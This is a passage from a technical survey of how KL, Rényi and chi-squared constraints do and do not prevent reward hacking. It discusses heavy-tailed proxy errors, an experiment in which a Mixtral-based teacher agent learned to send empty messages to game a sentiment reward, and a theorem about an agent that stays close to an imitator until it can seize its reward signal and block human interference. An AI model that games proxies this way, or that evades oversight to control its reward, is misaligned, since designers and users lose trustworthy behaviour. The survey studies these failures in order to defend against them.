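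In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish weak Goodhart effects, where further selection is useless, from strong ones, where it is harmful. If true utility is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error has an exponential tail, utility rises to a plateau as selection increases. If the error has a power-law tail, such as t⁻³, utility rises and then falls back to the level it had with no selection.

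For that power-law case, they estimate how selective a designer can safely be. If the proxy and true utility have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than the top 49% can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99 the limit is 14%, and safely taking the top 1% requires 0.99995. These figures don't apply generally. When true utility also has a power-law tail, though a thinner one than the error's, the harm starts much later, at about the top one in 4 million in one of their examples.

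El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system with a more realistic kind of error. The system adjusts its content when users ask for more or less of some quality, but their requests depend partly on what they have already seen. The designer's measure underestimates this dependence. Across 100,000 possible settings, the measure and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. The setting that scored highest on the measure, with 61,099, scored only 986 on the true goal, while another setting scored 56,539 on the true goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't present this simple simulation as strong evidence about real systems.

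### When expected harm has no limit

Under Corollary 1, utility V ends up at about the reference policy's level or lower. If V is light-tailed in both directions, a tiny KL divergence can't lower it much. But losses can be heavy-tailed too, and then Theorem 1 applies to them directly.

Let L be the loss from a response, with tail t⁻³ under the reference policy, and let true utility be −L. Suppose a bookkeeping fault records each loss as a gain of the same size, so that the proxy reward is L and the error is 2L. The policies in the table above then raise the proxy reward by 15 and lower true utility by 15, and the smallest KL divergence among them is 0.0003 nats. With c = 1,000 and t = 10⁹, the expected loss rises by 1,500 at a KL divergence of about 0.00005 nats. For any KL limit above zero and any amount of harm, some policy within the limit has an expected harm greater than that amount.

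The fault determines whether training favors such a policy, but these policies exist without it. If losses under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, a KL budget does not limit expected harm.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang show another way that harm can be unlimited, using an example where losses have a light, exponential tail. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of utility, but its tail is thicker where utility is worse. The highest proxy scores therefore tend to belong to very bad outcomes, and average utility falls towards minus infinity as selection becomes stricter. Because the losses are light-tailed, this fall requires an ever larger KL divergence. If the average loss starts at 1, a policy within 10 nats of the base policy can't raise it above about 13.6. A KL limit therefore limits the damage when losses are light-tailed, however the error depends on utility.

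### The tails of actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They measured the proxy reward rather than the error because the true utility was unknown. A light-tailed proxy suggests a light-tailed error, because if the error X were heavy-tailed, the true utility V would have to cancel its tail almost exactly to keep the proxy light-tailed.

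Kwa and colleagues first scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. The smaller model's rewards were approximately normal. Starling's had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but the data were consistent with either a light or a heavy tail. They then had Llama 2 7B-chat write 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens, and Starling's rewards for these were approximately normal. The second test matters more because the tail depends on the reference policy, and nobody would use a policy that generates random tokens.

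Samples of this size can reveal a tail such as t⁻³ if it governs the whole upper range of rewards, because the largest of 30,000 draws would typically be around 30, far above the average of 1.5. But they can't reveal a fault that affects one response in a million, and the theorem depends on such rare responses.

Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for high-reward sequences with an algorithm that repeatedly changes tokens to raise Starling's score. The best sequence it found had a reward of about 2.24, but its log-probability under the chat model was −1,339.7. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model. The paper gives the resulting gain in average reward as 0.02571, but the formula beside it, 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), gives about 0.019. A lost minus sign in the baseline reward would explain the difference. Either gain is tiny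 for 13.35 nats, which would be enough to keep only the best response in about 630,000.

These results are consistent with light tails but don't prove that the tails are light. The search covered a small part of the possible sequences, and both models are small by current standards. A reward model with a limited input length can't strictly have a heavy tail, because it has finitely many inputs and so a highest score. But the theorem's conclusion still holds approximately if the tail looks heavy up to very large rewards. Kwa and colleagues are more concerned about future rewards based on real-world outcomes, since many real-world quantities, such as financial returns, are heavy-tailed.

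### Whether training finds these policies

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 3 proves harmful policies exist within the constraint but doesn't show that training will find one. They think it more likely that, under a fixed penalty, both reward and KL would keep growing, which might also increase utility.

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that it samples. With a tail of t⁻³, the reference policy produces a reward above 10,000 about once in 10¹² responses, so a run of ten million responses would almost certainly not include one. It would include about ten with a reward above 100, and reinforcing those enough to raise the average reward by 15 takes about 1 nat of KL divergence. Training therefore can't reach the limit of high reward at almost zero KL if the extreme responses are isolated.

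Extreme responses may not be isolated from ordinary ones. Kwa and colleagues used PPO to train a billion-parameter language model, with a KL penalty that adjusted towards a target KL divergence of 0.5. They treated a reward model's score as true utility and added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the responses were reasonable but contained the word more often than usual. Later, the model repeated it constantly and the proxy reward exceeded a billion. Each additional "the" raised the reward, so training could reach the extreme responses gradually instead of sampling them by chance. Kwa and colleagues built this error deliberately and note that the outcome depends on the training settings.

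The paper also argues that two common ways of setting the constraint make the problem more likely. The first is to cap KL, or to adjust the penalty until KL reaches a target. Suppose ordinary good responses contribute 2 to the average proxy reward and rare, overrated ones contribute 100. To pursue even more extreme errors under the same KL limit, the policy has to reduce KL elsewhere. Making the overrated responses 10% rarer would lower the average proxy reward by 10, while giving up all the quality of the ordinary responses would lower it by only 2, so optimization favors giving up quality. This argument is informal, not a theorem.

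The second is to reward the policy only until its average reward is high enough. After that, extra reward adds almost nothing to the objective, so the policy can improve it only by reducing KL. With heavy-tailed errors, it can do this by making overrated responses rarer and more extreme, as in the lower rows of the table. Its average utility then ends up close to the reference policy's.

### Bounded rewards

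The simplest remedy is to bound the proxy reward. If it lies in a fixed range, its average can't change by more than √(KL/2) times the width of that range. At a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats, the average can rise by at most about 1.2% of that width.

In the example with tail t⁻³, suppose the designer clips rewards at 100, so that anything higher counts as 100. The policy with t = 10,000 then gains 0.1 instead of 15, and the policy with t = 1,000,000 gains 0.001. The policy with t = 100 still gains nearly 10, but its KL divergence is about 1 nat. Clipping removes the gains available at almost no KL divergence and leaves those that require a noticeable change in behaviour. It doesn't prevent ordinary reward hacking, since the museum example involved no reward above 4.

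Clipping can also introduce error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits really are heavy-tailed. If its reward is clipped, a large loss and a ruinous one receive the same reward. In Atari games, by contrast, researchers routinely clip changes in score to between −1 and 1, which does little harm because the score isn't what they ultimately care about. A bounded proxy removes the incentive to seek extreme scores, but it doesn't limit true losses. If those losses are heavy-tailed, a policy within a small KL budget can still have a very large expected loss.

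### Charging more for large probability ratios

Another remedy is to replace KL with a measure that increases faster when a policy makes rare responses common. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose Rényi divergence, defined for an order α greater than 1 as

$$D_\alpha(\pi\|\pi_0)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_y\pi_0(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

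As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence of order α becomes KL divergence. Higher orders give more weight to large ratios. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence. For the policy with t = 10,000, it is 13.8 nats, while KL divergence is 0.02 nats.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on Rényi divergence also limits the gain in proxy reward for rewards whose tails satisfy

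$$\Pr(|r|\ge t)\le 2e^{-(t/K)^\theta}$$

for some positive K and θ. These tails are heavy when θ is below 1. However, a power law such as t⁻³ eventually exceeds every function of this form, so the theorem doesn't cover the example in the table. Its limit is also loose. With θ = 0.5 and α = 2, it allows a gain of at least 8.9 times the reward's scale even when the two policies are identical and the true gain is zero. The theorem therefore guarantees that the gain is finite, but not that it is small.

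For best-of-n sampling and the same class of tails, they prove that the reward gain grows no faster than a power of ln n. Best-of-n sampling also gives some protection when the tail is heavier. With a tail of t⁻³, best-of-1,000 raises the average reward by about 12 at a KL divergence of 5.9 nats, whereas the policies in the table gain 15 at a far smaller divergence. But utility can still fall back when the proxy reward rises more slowly, as the simulations by Kwa and colleagues showed.

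To test Rényi penalties, Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for up to 1,500 steps against a small reward model, and used a stronger one to measure true reward. The small model's scores had light tails, so they raised the scores to a power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping their signs. With a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and 3 becomes 6,561, but the ranking of responses stays the same. Under a KL penalty, true reward rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it usually rose and levelled off. They saw the same pattern when they added heavy-tailed noise to the rewards instead, and in a test with a policy trained to exploit a reward model's weaknesses.

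Zhang and colleagues used β = 1 for every order. Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so the same β penalizes a given policy at least as heavily at higher orders. Some of the improvement may come from this stronger penalty rather than from the choice of measure. Comparing the results with KL penalties at several larger values of β would help separate the two effects.

### Scores and checks in plan repair

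Suppose an executor is told to restore a plan's average score with as little KL divergence as possible from a trusted planner. This objective is like the one that stops rewarding a policy once its average is high enough. If the score includes refunds, a database fault might occasionally list a refund of a million dollars. The executor could then restore the average by choosing repairs with these refunds for a few travellers in every 100,000 and leaving everyone else's trip broken. Pass-or-fail checks prevent this because each repair counts for at most one success, so an average of 0.95 requires repairs that pass for 95% of travellers.

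## A learned imitation as the reference policy: low divergence from the model, high divergence from the person

A limit on distance from a reference policy protects people only if the reference policy behaves acceptably. Developers would like to measure distance from a trusted person, but nobody can write down a person's action probabilities, so they train a model to imitate people and measure distance from the model instead. Cohen and colleagues show that a policy can stay close to such a model while doing things the person would never do. Their result doesn't require heavy tails, since the utility function in their theorem lies between 0 and 1.

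### The gap between the model and the person

Suppose a travel agent never cancels a customer's whole trip without asking, and a model of her work gives that action a probability of 0.5%. Her KL divergence from the model, averaged over her own behaviour, is −ln 0.995, or about 0.005 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. A new policy that copies the model exactly has zero KL divergence from the model but infinite KL divergence from the travel agent, because it sometimes does something she never does.

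Cohen and colleagues use an example of this form to prove that KL violates the triangle inequality, the rule that two short distances can't add up to a long one. An exact formula shows where the extra divergence comes from. If τ is the person's policy, π₀ the model and π the new policy, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\tau)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\tau(y)}\right].$$

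A KL budget limits only the new policy's divergence from the model. The expectation at the end measures how much the model overestimates the person's probabilities, averaged over the new policy's actions.

*Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) describes language-model pretraining as maximum-likelihood learning, which keeps a different divergence, KL(τ‖π₀), small. That divergence averages over what the person does, so it barely increases when the model gives a little probability to actions she never takes. The new policy can then choose those actions.

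### Why a careful imitator can't rule out simple behaviour

Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealized imitator to find out how much a reward-maximizing policy can exploit this. The imitator considers every computer program that might describe how the person chooses actions. A program that is n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations count for more. After each action, the imitator multiplies every program's weight by the probability the program gave that action, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Its prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions. This method, called Solomonoff induction, cannot be computed exactly, but it is a formal model of very careful and open-minded prediction.

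Consider an event that has never happened before, such as the first booking through a newly opened airport. For every program s, there is a longer program s′ that behaves like s until the event happens and then maximizes the reward. Let Δ be the number of extra bits in s′.

1. The program s′ starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of s.
2. Until the event happens, s and s′ make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights.
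3. The weights of all the programs s sum to 1, so the weights of the programs s′ sum to at least 2^(−Δ).
4. After the event, the imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-maximizing policy gives it.

The log-ratio of the two probabilities can't exceed Δ ln 2, so the reward-maximizing policy's KL divergence from the imitator is at most Δ ln 2 nats. (Theorem 1 in the paper states a looser limit, Δ/ln 2.) The Δ ln 2 limit applies to the total divergence over the rest of the agent's lifetime, however long, and holds even if the person would never act as the policy does. An optimizer that finds the best policy within a KL budget of this size therefore earns at least as much proxy reward as the reward-maximizing policy.

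The extra bits describe the event, the reward function, a target for how much reward to obtain and a fixed amount of code for the search. A reward function that adds up rewards has a very short description. The target is harder to describe briefly, because the program needs it multiplied by the probability the imitator gave to everything observed so far. Cohen and colleagues note that the target can be adjusted to make this product a simple number, possibly with some loss of reward.

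The main concern is an agent that could obtain near-maximal reward only by taking control of its own reward signal and stopping people from interfering. Such an agent could follow the imitator exactly at first, which adds no KL divergence, and save its whole KL budget for the first suitable event.

The theorem doesn't show that every small budget fails. A limit of 20 nats corresponds to about 29 bits, less than four bytes of code. If the search code alone takes 100 bytes, Δ is at least 800 bits and the theorem's limit is at least about 555 nats. But a limit on the per-token average can permit a total this large. An average of 0.001 nats per token allows 1,000 nats over a million tokens.

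### Why more data helps so slowly

More data removes some of these opportunities, because an event that has already happened is no longer unprecedented, but others always remain. For example, the event "this is step number t" has never happened before, and describing it takes little more than log₂ t bits. With this event, ten times as much data raises Δ by only about 4 bits, which raises the KL limit by less than 3 nats.

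Some step numbers, such as 10 to the power of 100, have much shorter descriptions. Cohen and colleagues use such numbers to prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. But that event may lie far beyond the agent's lifetime, so the logarithmic estimate is more useful for an agent that acts for a limited time.

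Cohen and colleagues point out that developers of self-driving cars have enormous datasets and still encounter unprecedented road conditions all the time.

Language models don't carry out Solomonoff induction, but Cohen and colleagues cite Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalize well because they approximate its preference for short programs. They ran an experiment to see whether an agent can exploit a real language model in a similar way, rather than take this for granted.

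### A teacher that learned to say nothing

The experiment used the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. The model played a student in a conversation where the agent played the teacher, and it also served as the reference policy. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply was, as scored by a small sentiment model. Each episode ended at 256 tokens, and later rewards counted as much as earlier ones.

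Cohen and colleagues trained agents with total budgets of 10 and 20 nats per episode. One output of the agent's network set how much of the remaining budget to use on the next token, so the agent could learn when to diverge from the model. They raised the budget gradually from zero during the first half of training.

The agents learned to say nothing. An empty message from the teacher tended to produce an empty reply, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. Silent exchanges are also shorter, so more of them fit in an episode. If an ordinary exchange takes 40 tokens and a silent one takes 8, an episode has room for 6 ordinary exchanges, worth at most 6 points, or 32 silent ones, worth 16. The agent with a KL budget of 20 nats also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for even more replies. The agent with 10 nats couldn't make this switch or stay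 silent every time, but it used almost all of its budget trying to establish the pattern of silence.

Most of the divergence came in the first few responses, because a language model tends to continue the pattern in front of it. Suppose Mixtral gives the first empty message a probability of 1 in 1,000, the second 1 in 10, and each of the next twenty 9 in 10. An agent that always stays silent then has a total KL divergence of 6.9 + 2.3 + 2.1, or 11.3 nats. If all 22 empty messages had a probability of 1 in 1,000, the total would be 152 nats.

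GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the first system in each pair.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Base model against 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

The 95% confidence intervals extend 2 to 5 percentage points on either side, which implies about 300 comparisons per cell. They don't reflect differences between training runs, and there were only three runs with 20 nats and four with 10. Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent obtained much less reward than the others. The remaining runs still show that a 10-nat budget permits this behaviour, but they overstate how reliably training produces it. The paper reports no human judgements, though the change is obvious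 in its printed transcripts.

A divergence of 10 nats is enough to turn a probability of about 1 in 22,000 into certainty. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even 1 in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." They conclude that the agent is probably more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the data, although it is within 10 nats of the model. This is an informal guess, and it applies better to an agent that is always silent than to the 10-nat agent, which was silent only some of the time.

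The experiment supports most of the argument behind the theorem, but not the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple because they are nearly optimal, since silence would be a simple policy under any reward.

### Total and per-token budgets

Cohen and colleagues continued training with episodes of 512 tokens and the same total KL budgets, which halved the average KL divergence per token. The share of empty messages stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20 nats, so the lower divergence per token did not make the agents act more like the base model in this respect. Once an agent had established a pattern of empty messages, a longer episode contained more of them.

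The per-token average can therefore be the same for very different behaviour. A 10-nat budget over 256 tokens and a 20-nat budget over 512 both average 0.039 nats per token, but the agent with the larger total can make silence much more reliable.

A strict cap on every token works better than a cap on the average, because the agent can't save its budget for one large change. But it may only delay the switch, because a small increase in a rare action's probability at every token can still make that action likely to happen at least once, as in the earlier 500-step example. If the action is an empty message, the language model itself then makes further empty messages more likely. A total budget also limits how many of these attempts the agent can make.

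### Total variation with a perfect reference policy

As explained earlier, optimization under a limit on total variation alone raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the proxy reward, even when the reference policy is the trusted person and not a model of her. Such a limit is therefore not an attractive remedy for the imitator's small errors, although total variation responds less strongly to rare actions.

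If a permitted policy increases the probability of an action that isn't optimal, moving a little of that extra probability to an optimal action would raise the expected reward without raising the total variation. So the best permitted policy increases the probability of optimal actions only.

In the earlier museum example, a KL penalty with β = 1 moved 14.3% of the probability away from the brief answer, mostly to the complete and correct one. A total variation limit of the same size moves all 14.3% to the invented answer, which has the highest proxy reward. Average true utility then falls from 1.10 to 0.96, whereas the KL penalty raised it to 1.21. If the reference policy never invented details, any finite KL limit would keep the invented answer's probability at zero, but the total variation limit would still allow it to reach 14.3%.

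### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues therefore keep KL and change the reference policy. They propose using the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns to it. These probabilities usually sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person what to do.

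Suppose two equally plausible models describe what the travel agent does when an airline cancels a flight.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book another flight | 70% | 60% | 65% | 60% |
| Switch to a train | 29% | 40% | 34.5% | 29% |
| Cancel the whole trip | 1% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Ask the travel agent | – | – | – | 11% |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator uses the average, which lets a new policy with a budget of one nat cancel about 30% of trips. If the reference uses the minimum instead, no finite budget lets the new policy cancel any. Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

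If the person's true policy is one of the plausible models, the minimum probability those models assign to an action never exceeds the person's own probability for it. The expectation in the formula at the start of this section is then zero or negative, so a policy within b nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within b nats of the person, even though KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality in general.

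The guarantee depends on keeping the true policy among the plausible models. The imitator ranks its models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. If the true model starts with weight w, the probability that its weight ever falls below δw is at most δ, so any α below δw keeps it in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. If w is one in a million and δ is 1%, α must be below one in 100 million. Developers don't know w, so they must estimate it. A smaller α is safer, but it keeps more models, which leads to more disagreement among them and more questions.

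Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the sum of the cubes of the question probabilities over all time is finite, so the questions become rarer. The imitator could still ask many questions. If the probability of asking at step t were t^(−0.34), the sum would be finite, but the imitator would ask about 14,000 questions in its first million steps.

In one toy example, an imitator learned to choose restaurant features for three demanding clients of a travel agency, starting with about 530,000 candidate models of the employee who usually did this. A client would quit if the choices clearly stopped matching their preferences. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator averaged about 487 questions per run, and no client quit. However, the true model was always among the candidates, which a developer can't guarantee for a real person.

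Using this imitator as the reference policy also makes the KL limit harder for the optimizer to meet. In the table above, the probabilities of the three actions sum to 89%, so a policy that never asks has a KL divergence of at least ln(1/0.89), or 0.12 nats, from the pessimistic imitator at every such decision. It would reach a 10-nat limit in about 85 decisions. If the models disagree completely, every action has probability zero and no policy that acts can meet the limit. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the optimizer decline to act and, preferably, ask a person instead. They accept that this restricts how far the system can exceed human performance.

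The main obstacle is computation. Cohen and colleagues did not test this imitator experimentally because nobody knew how to approximate it for large models. They hesitate to recommend substituting a small ensemble of trained models where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every plausible explanation of the data. An error shared by every member would also appear in the minimum taken across them.

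### Attempts at a practical version

*POETS* (2026) trains an ensemble of language-model policies that share most of their parameters, using almost the same memory and computation as standard training. But the ensemble represents uncertainty about rewards, not about a person's behaviour, and *POETS* picks one policy at random to encourage exploration. A pessimistic imitator would instead need to combine the policies by taking the minimum of their probabilities.

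*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that comes close to this and that developers can run on existing models. It draws a response from one of k models at random, then calculates the probability that each model gives that response. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all k. After R rejections, it gives no answer. With s = 1, the method weights each response by the lowest probability that any model gives it, as the pessimistic imitator does with actions.

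However "unsafe" is defined, the method's probability of producing an unsafe response is at most R times the average for the s safest models, and the developer doesn't need to know which models those are. Kalai and colleagues tested the method on three image sources, one of which hid a fictitious credit card number in its pictures. Over 30 prompts, the method never returned a picture with a hidden number. With R = 1 it gave no answer for 37% of prompts, and with R = 4 it answered all of them. The test was deliberately simple, and with so few prompts the true failure rate could still be as high as 12%.

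The method is harder to apply to language models because two safe models may rarely assign similar probabilities to the same long response, in which case it seldom returns an answer. Agreement also doesn't help when the models share a weakness. Several models trained on similar text would probably all continue a run of empty messages, as Mixtral did. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) adds that the protection weakens sharply when an adversary controls the unsafe models, and proposes identifying and excluding those models.

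*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) keeps the idea of asking for help but changes the optimizer. Its agent's actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent treats a reward of −L as possible. In unprecedented situations, an open-minded agent can't rule out that large loss, so its expected reward drops and it hands control to a trusted mentor. The reasoning behind Theorem 1 now favors safety, because the agent can't dismiss simple hypotheses about what will happen after a new event. If a catastrophe can be described in n bits and L is at least a constant times 2ⁿ, the agent is never the first to cause it. The agent also avoids harmless novelties, and like the pessimistic imitator, it can't be computed exactly. The paper contains no experiments.

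In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study agents that can make mistakes they can't undo. Their algorithm asks a mentor for help and applies the answers to similar situations. They prove that, under standard assumptions, its average shortfall in reward and how often it asks both approach zero over time.

Plan repair suits consensus methods better than free-form text does, because an executor often chooses from a short list. Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap between models when the possible outputs are tightly specified. Suppose one sound planner chooses among three replacement flights with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and a second sound planner chooses among them with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. A faulty third planner always picks a fourth flight that lands in the wrong city. With s = 2 and R = 4,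 consensus sampling never picks the fourth flight. It finds an acceptable replacement about 91% of the time, and the executor can ask the traveller in the remaining cases.

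## Closeness in visited states: occupancy measures and chi-squared divergence

Most of the constraints discussed so far compare action probabilities, although designers usually care about where the actions lead. Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalize the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures, which record how often each policy visits each state or takes each action there. They prove that a strong enough penalty keeps a policy trained on an imperfect proxy from doing worse than the reference policy. The designer has to know how closely the proxy tracks true utility to set the penalty well, and must estimate the divergence from samples to apply it.

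### Why similar actions can lead to different states

Suppose a robot starts in a room with a one-way exit. At each step it leaves with probability 1% under the reference policy and 2% under a new one. The KL divergence at each step in the room is only 0.004 nats, but with γ = 0.99, the share of discounted time the robot spends outside rises from 50% to 66%. If the probabilities of leaving are 0.01% and 0.02% and γ is 0.9999, the KL divergence falls to 0.00004 nats, and the share still rises from 50% to 67%.

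Laidlaw and colleagues use a one-way exit like this to prove a negative result. Suppose a designer penalizes the average per-step divergence between action distributions, using KL, chi-squared or a similar measure, with any scaling. For every correlation between proxy and true reward below 1, there is an environment in which some policy improves the penalized proxy reward but lowers the true reward. To prove this, they fix the penalty first, then make the horizon so long that the penalty is too small to matter.

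This result doesn't cover a penalty on total divergence, which grows with the horizon. The KL divergence between two occupancy measures can't exceed the discounted total of the KL divergences between the policies' action distributions, because the policies differ only in how they choose actions. In the first robot example, the total is 0.13 nats and the occupancy KL is about 0.06.

A large change in actions can also be harmless. If the reference policy always enters a hall by the left door and the new policy always uses the right one, the KL divergence between their actions is infinite, but the robot ends up in the same hall either way. This difference changes the occupancy measure over states and actions, but not the one over states alone. The theorem below also holds for states alone, provided that neither reward depends on the action.

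### A definition of reward hacking

Laidlaw and colleagues call a reward function a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

Requiring a positive correlation excludes rewards that were never reasonable, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. It still allows the proxy to be completely wrong in states the reference policy never visits. In the traffic example, average speed stops correlating with short commutes once cars block the on-ramps. A learned reward usually meets the definition. If its mean squared error over the reference policy's visits is at most 10% of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least 0.9.

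This definition of reward hacking is narrower than the one used elsewhere in this report, because a fall in true utility counts only if it drops below the reference policy's. A policy that doubles true utility and then loses half the gain by exploiting the proxy would not count.

### How far a mean can move

Let μ₀ and μ be the occupancy measures of the reference policy and the new policy, scaled so that each sums to 1. A policy's average reward is then the mean of the reward over its occupancy measure. The proof relies on a bound on how much any such mean can change between μ₀ and μ.

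Let X be any quantity with mean m and standard deviation σ under μ₀. Since μ and μ₀ both sum to 1, subtracting m from X doesn't affect the difference between its means:

$$\mathbb E_\mu[X]-\mathbb E_{\mu_0}[X]=\sum(\mu-\mu_0)(X-m)=\sum\sqrt{\mu_0}\,(X-m)\cdot\frac{\mu-\mu_0}{\sqrt{\mu_0}}.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products can't exceed the product of the square roots of the two sums of squares. Here the sums of squares are σ² and the chi-squared divergence, so

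$$\mathbb E_\mu[X]-\mathbb E_{\mu_0}[X]\le\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu\|\mu_0)}.$$

The inequality requires X to have finite variance under the reference policy and the new policy to visit nothing that the reference policy never visits.

### The lower bound on true reward

As in the section on heavy tails, let U be the proxy reward and V true utility, now for a single state and action. The proof applies the inequality to

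$$X=\frac{U}{\sigma_U}-r\,\frac{V}{\sigma_V}.$$

Its variance is 1 + r² − 2r², or 1 − r². Rearranging gives Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues:

$$\frac{\mathbb E_\mu[V]-\mathbb E_{\mu_0}[V]}{\sigma_V}\ge\frac1r\left(\frac{\mathbb E_\mu[U]-\mathbb E_{\mu_0}[U]}{\sigma_U}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu\|\mu_0)}\right).$$

The right-hand side contains the proxy reward, which the designer can measure, and a penalty. Maximizing it is equivalent to maximizing

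$$\mathbb E_\mu[U]-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu\|\mu_0)},\qquad\lambda=\sigma_U\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

The reference policy has zero gain and zero penalty, so the best policy's proxy gain is at least as large as its penalty. The best policy's true reward is therefore no lower than the reference policy's. This also holds for any larger λ, but at λ = σ_U no policy's proxy gain can exceed its penalty, so the reference policy is already optimal. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the suggested λ only to 0.87σ_U, while 0.9 reduces it to 0.44σ_U and 0.99 to 0.14σ_U.

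In the earlier museum example, the correlation between proxy and true utility is 0.92, which gives λ = 0.126. The table compares this penalty with the best possible KL penalty.

| Policy | Brief and correct | Complete and correct | Invented details | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 1.10 |
| KL penalty, best β | 63% | 31% | 6% | 1.25 |
| Chi-squared penalty, suggested λ | 0% | 94% | 6% | 1.87 |

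Both penalties leave the invented answer at about 6%, but the chi-squared penalty lets the policy move almost entirely to the complete answer. The theorem guarantees a gain in true utility of at least 0.62, and the actual gain is 0.77.

To set λ, though, the designer has to know r, which requires true scores for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. A sample of 500 answers has a 61% chance of containing none with invented details. In that case the proxy and true utility agree on every answer in the sample, so the estimated correlation is 1. The suggested λ is then zero, which removes the penalty, and the policy invents details in every answer.

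The guarantee can also be too conservative. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where some policy improves both rewards, but no policy raises the lower bound above zero.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst case exactly. Let u be the new policy's gain in proxy reward, divided by σ_U. They consider every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy, and find that the gain in true reward, divided by σ_V, is at least

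$$r\,u-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu\|\mu_0)-u^2}.$$

For the chi-squared policy in the table, this guarantees the full gain of 0.77. The guaranteed gain equals the actual gain only because the example has so few answers.

### Heavy tails and finite variance

The inequality also partly solves the problem of heavy-tailed rewards. For a reward whose tail falls off as t⁻³, Kwa and colleagues' construction raises the average reward by about 15 while the KL divergence approaches zero. This reward has a standard deviation of 0.87, so any policy that achieves that gain must have a chi-squared divergence of at least about 300.

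The policies in the construction have a much larger divergence than that. They raise the probability of exceeding t from t⁻³ to c/t, with c = 10, and chi-squared divergence squares the new probability and divides by the old one. For a general tail t⁻ᵃ, this gives approximately

$$\chi^2\approx\frac{(c/t)^2}{t^{-a}}=c^2\,t^{\,a-2}.$$

| Threshold t | Chi-squared, tail t⁻³ | Chi-squared, tail t⁻² | Chi-squared, tail t⁻¹·⁵ |
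|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 9.8 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 100 | 0.1 |

With tail t⁻³, pursuing more extreme rewards now requires a larger divergence. With exponents below 2, the divergence shrinks as t rises, and for t⁻¹·⁵ the average reward still rises by about 30. The variance is infinite for exponents of 2 or less, so the inequality gives no limit and the correlation r is undefined. A designer might not notice, because any finite sample has a finite standard deviation, so λ can still be computed.

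The inequality can be applied to losses instead of rewards, and it then limits expected harm without any assumption about the proxy. If losses have the tail t⁻³, a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 1 can raise the average loss by at most 0.87, whereas no KL budget, however small, limits the increase.

### The experiments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments with known reward hacking:

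- The traffic simulator has average speed as its proxy, as described above.
- In a pandemic simulator, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits the political cost.
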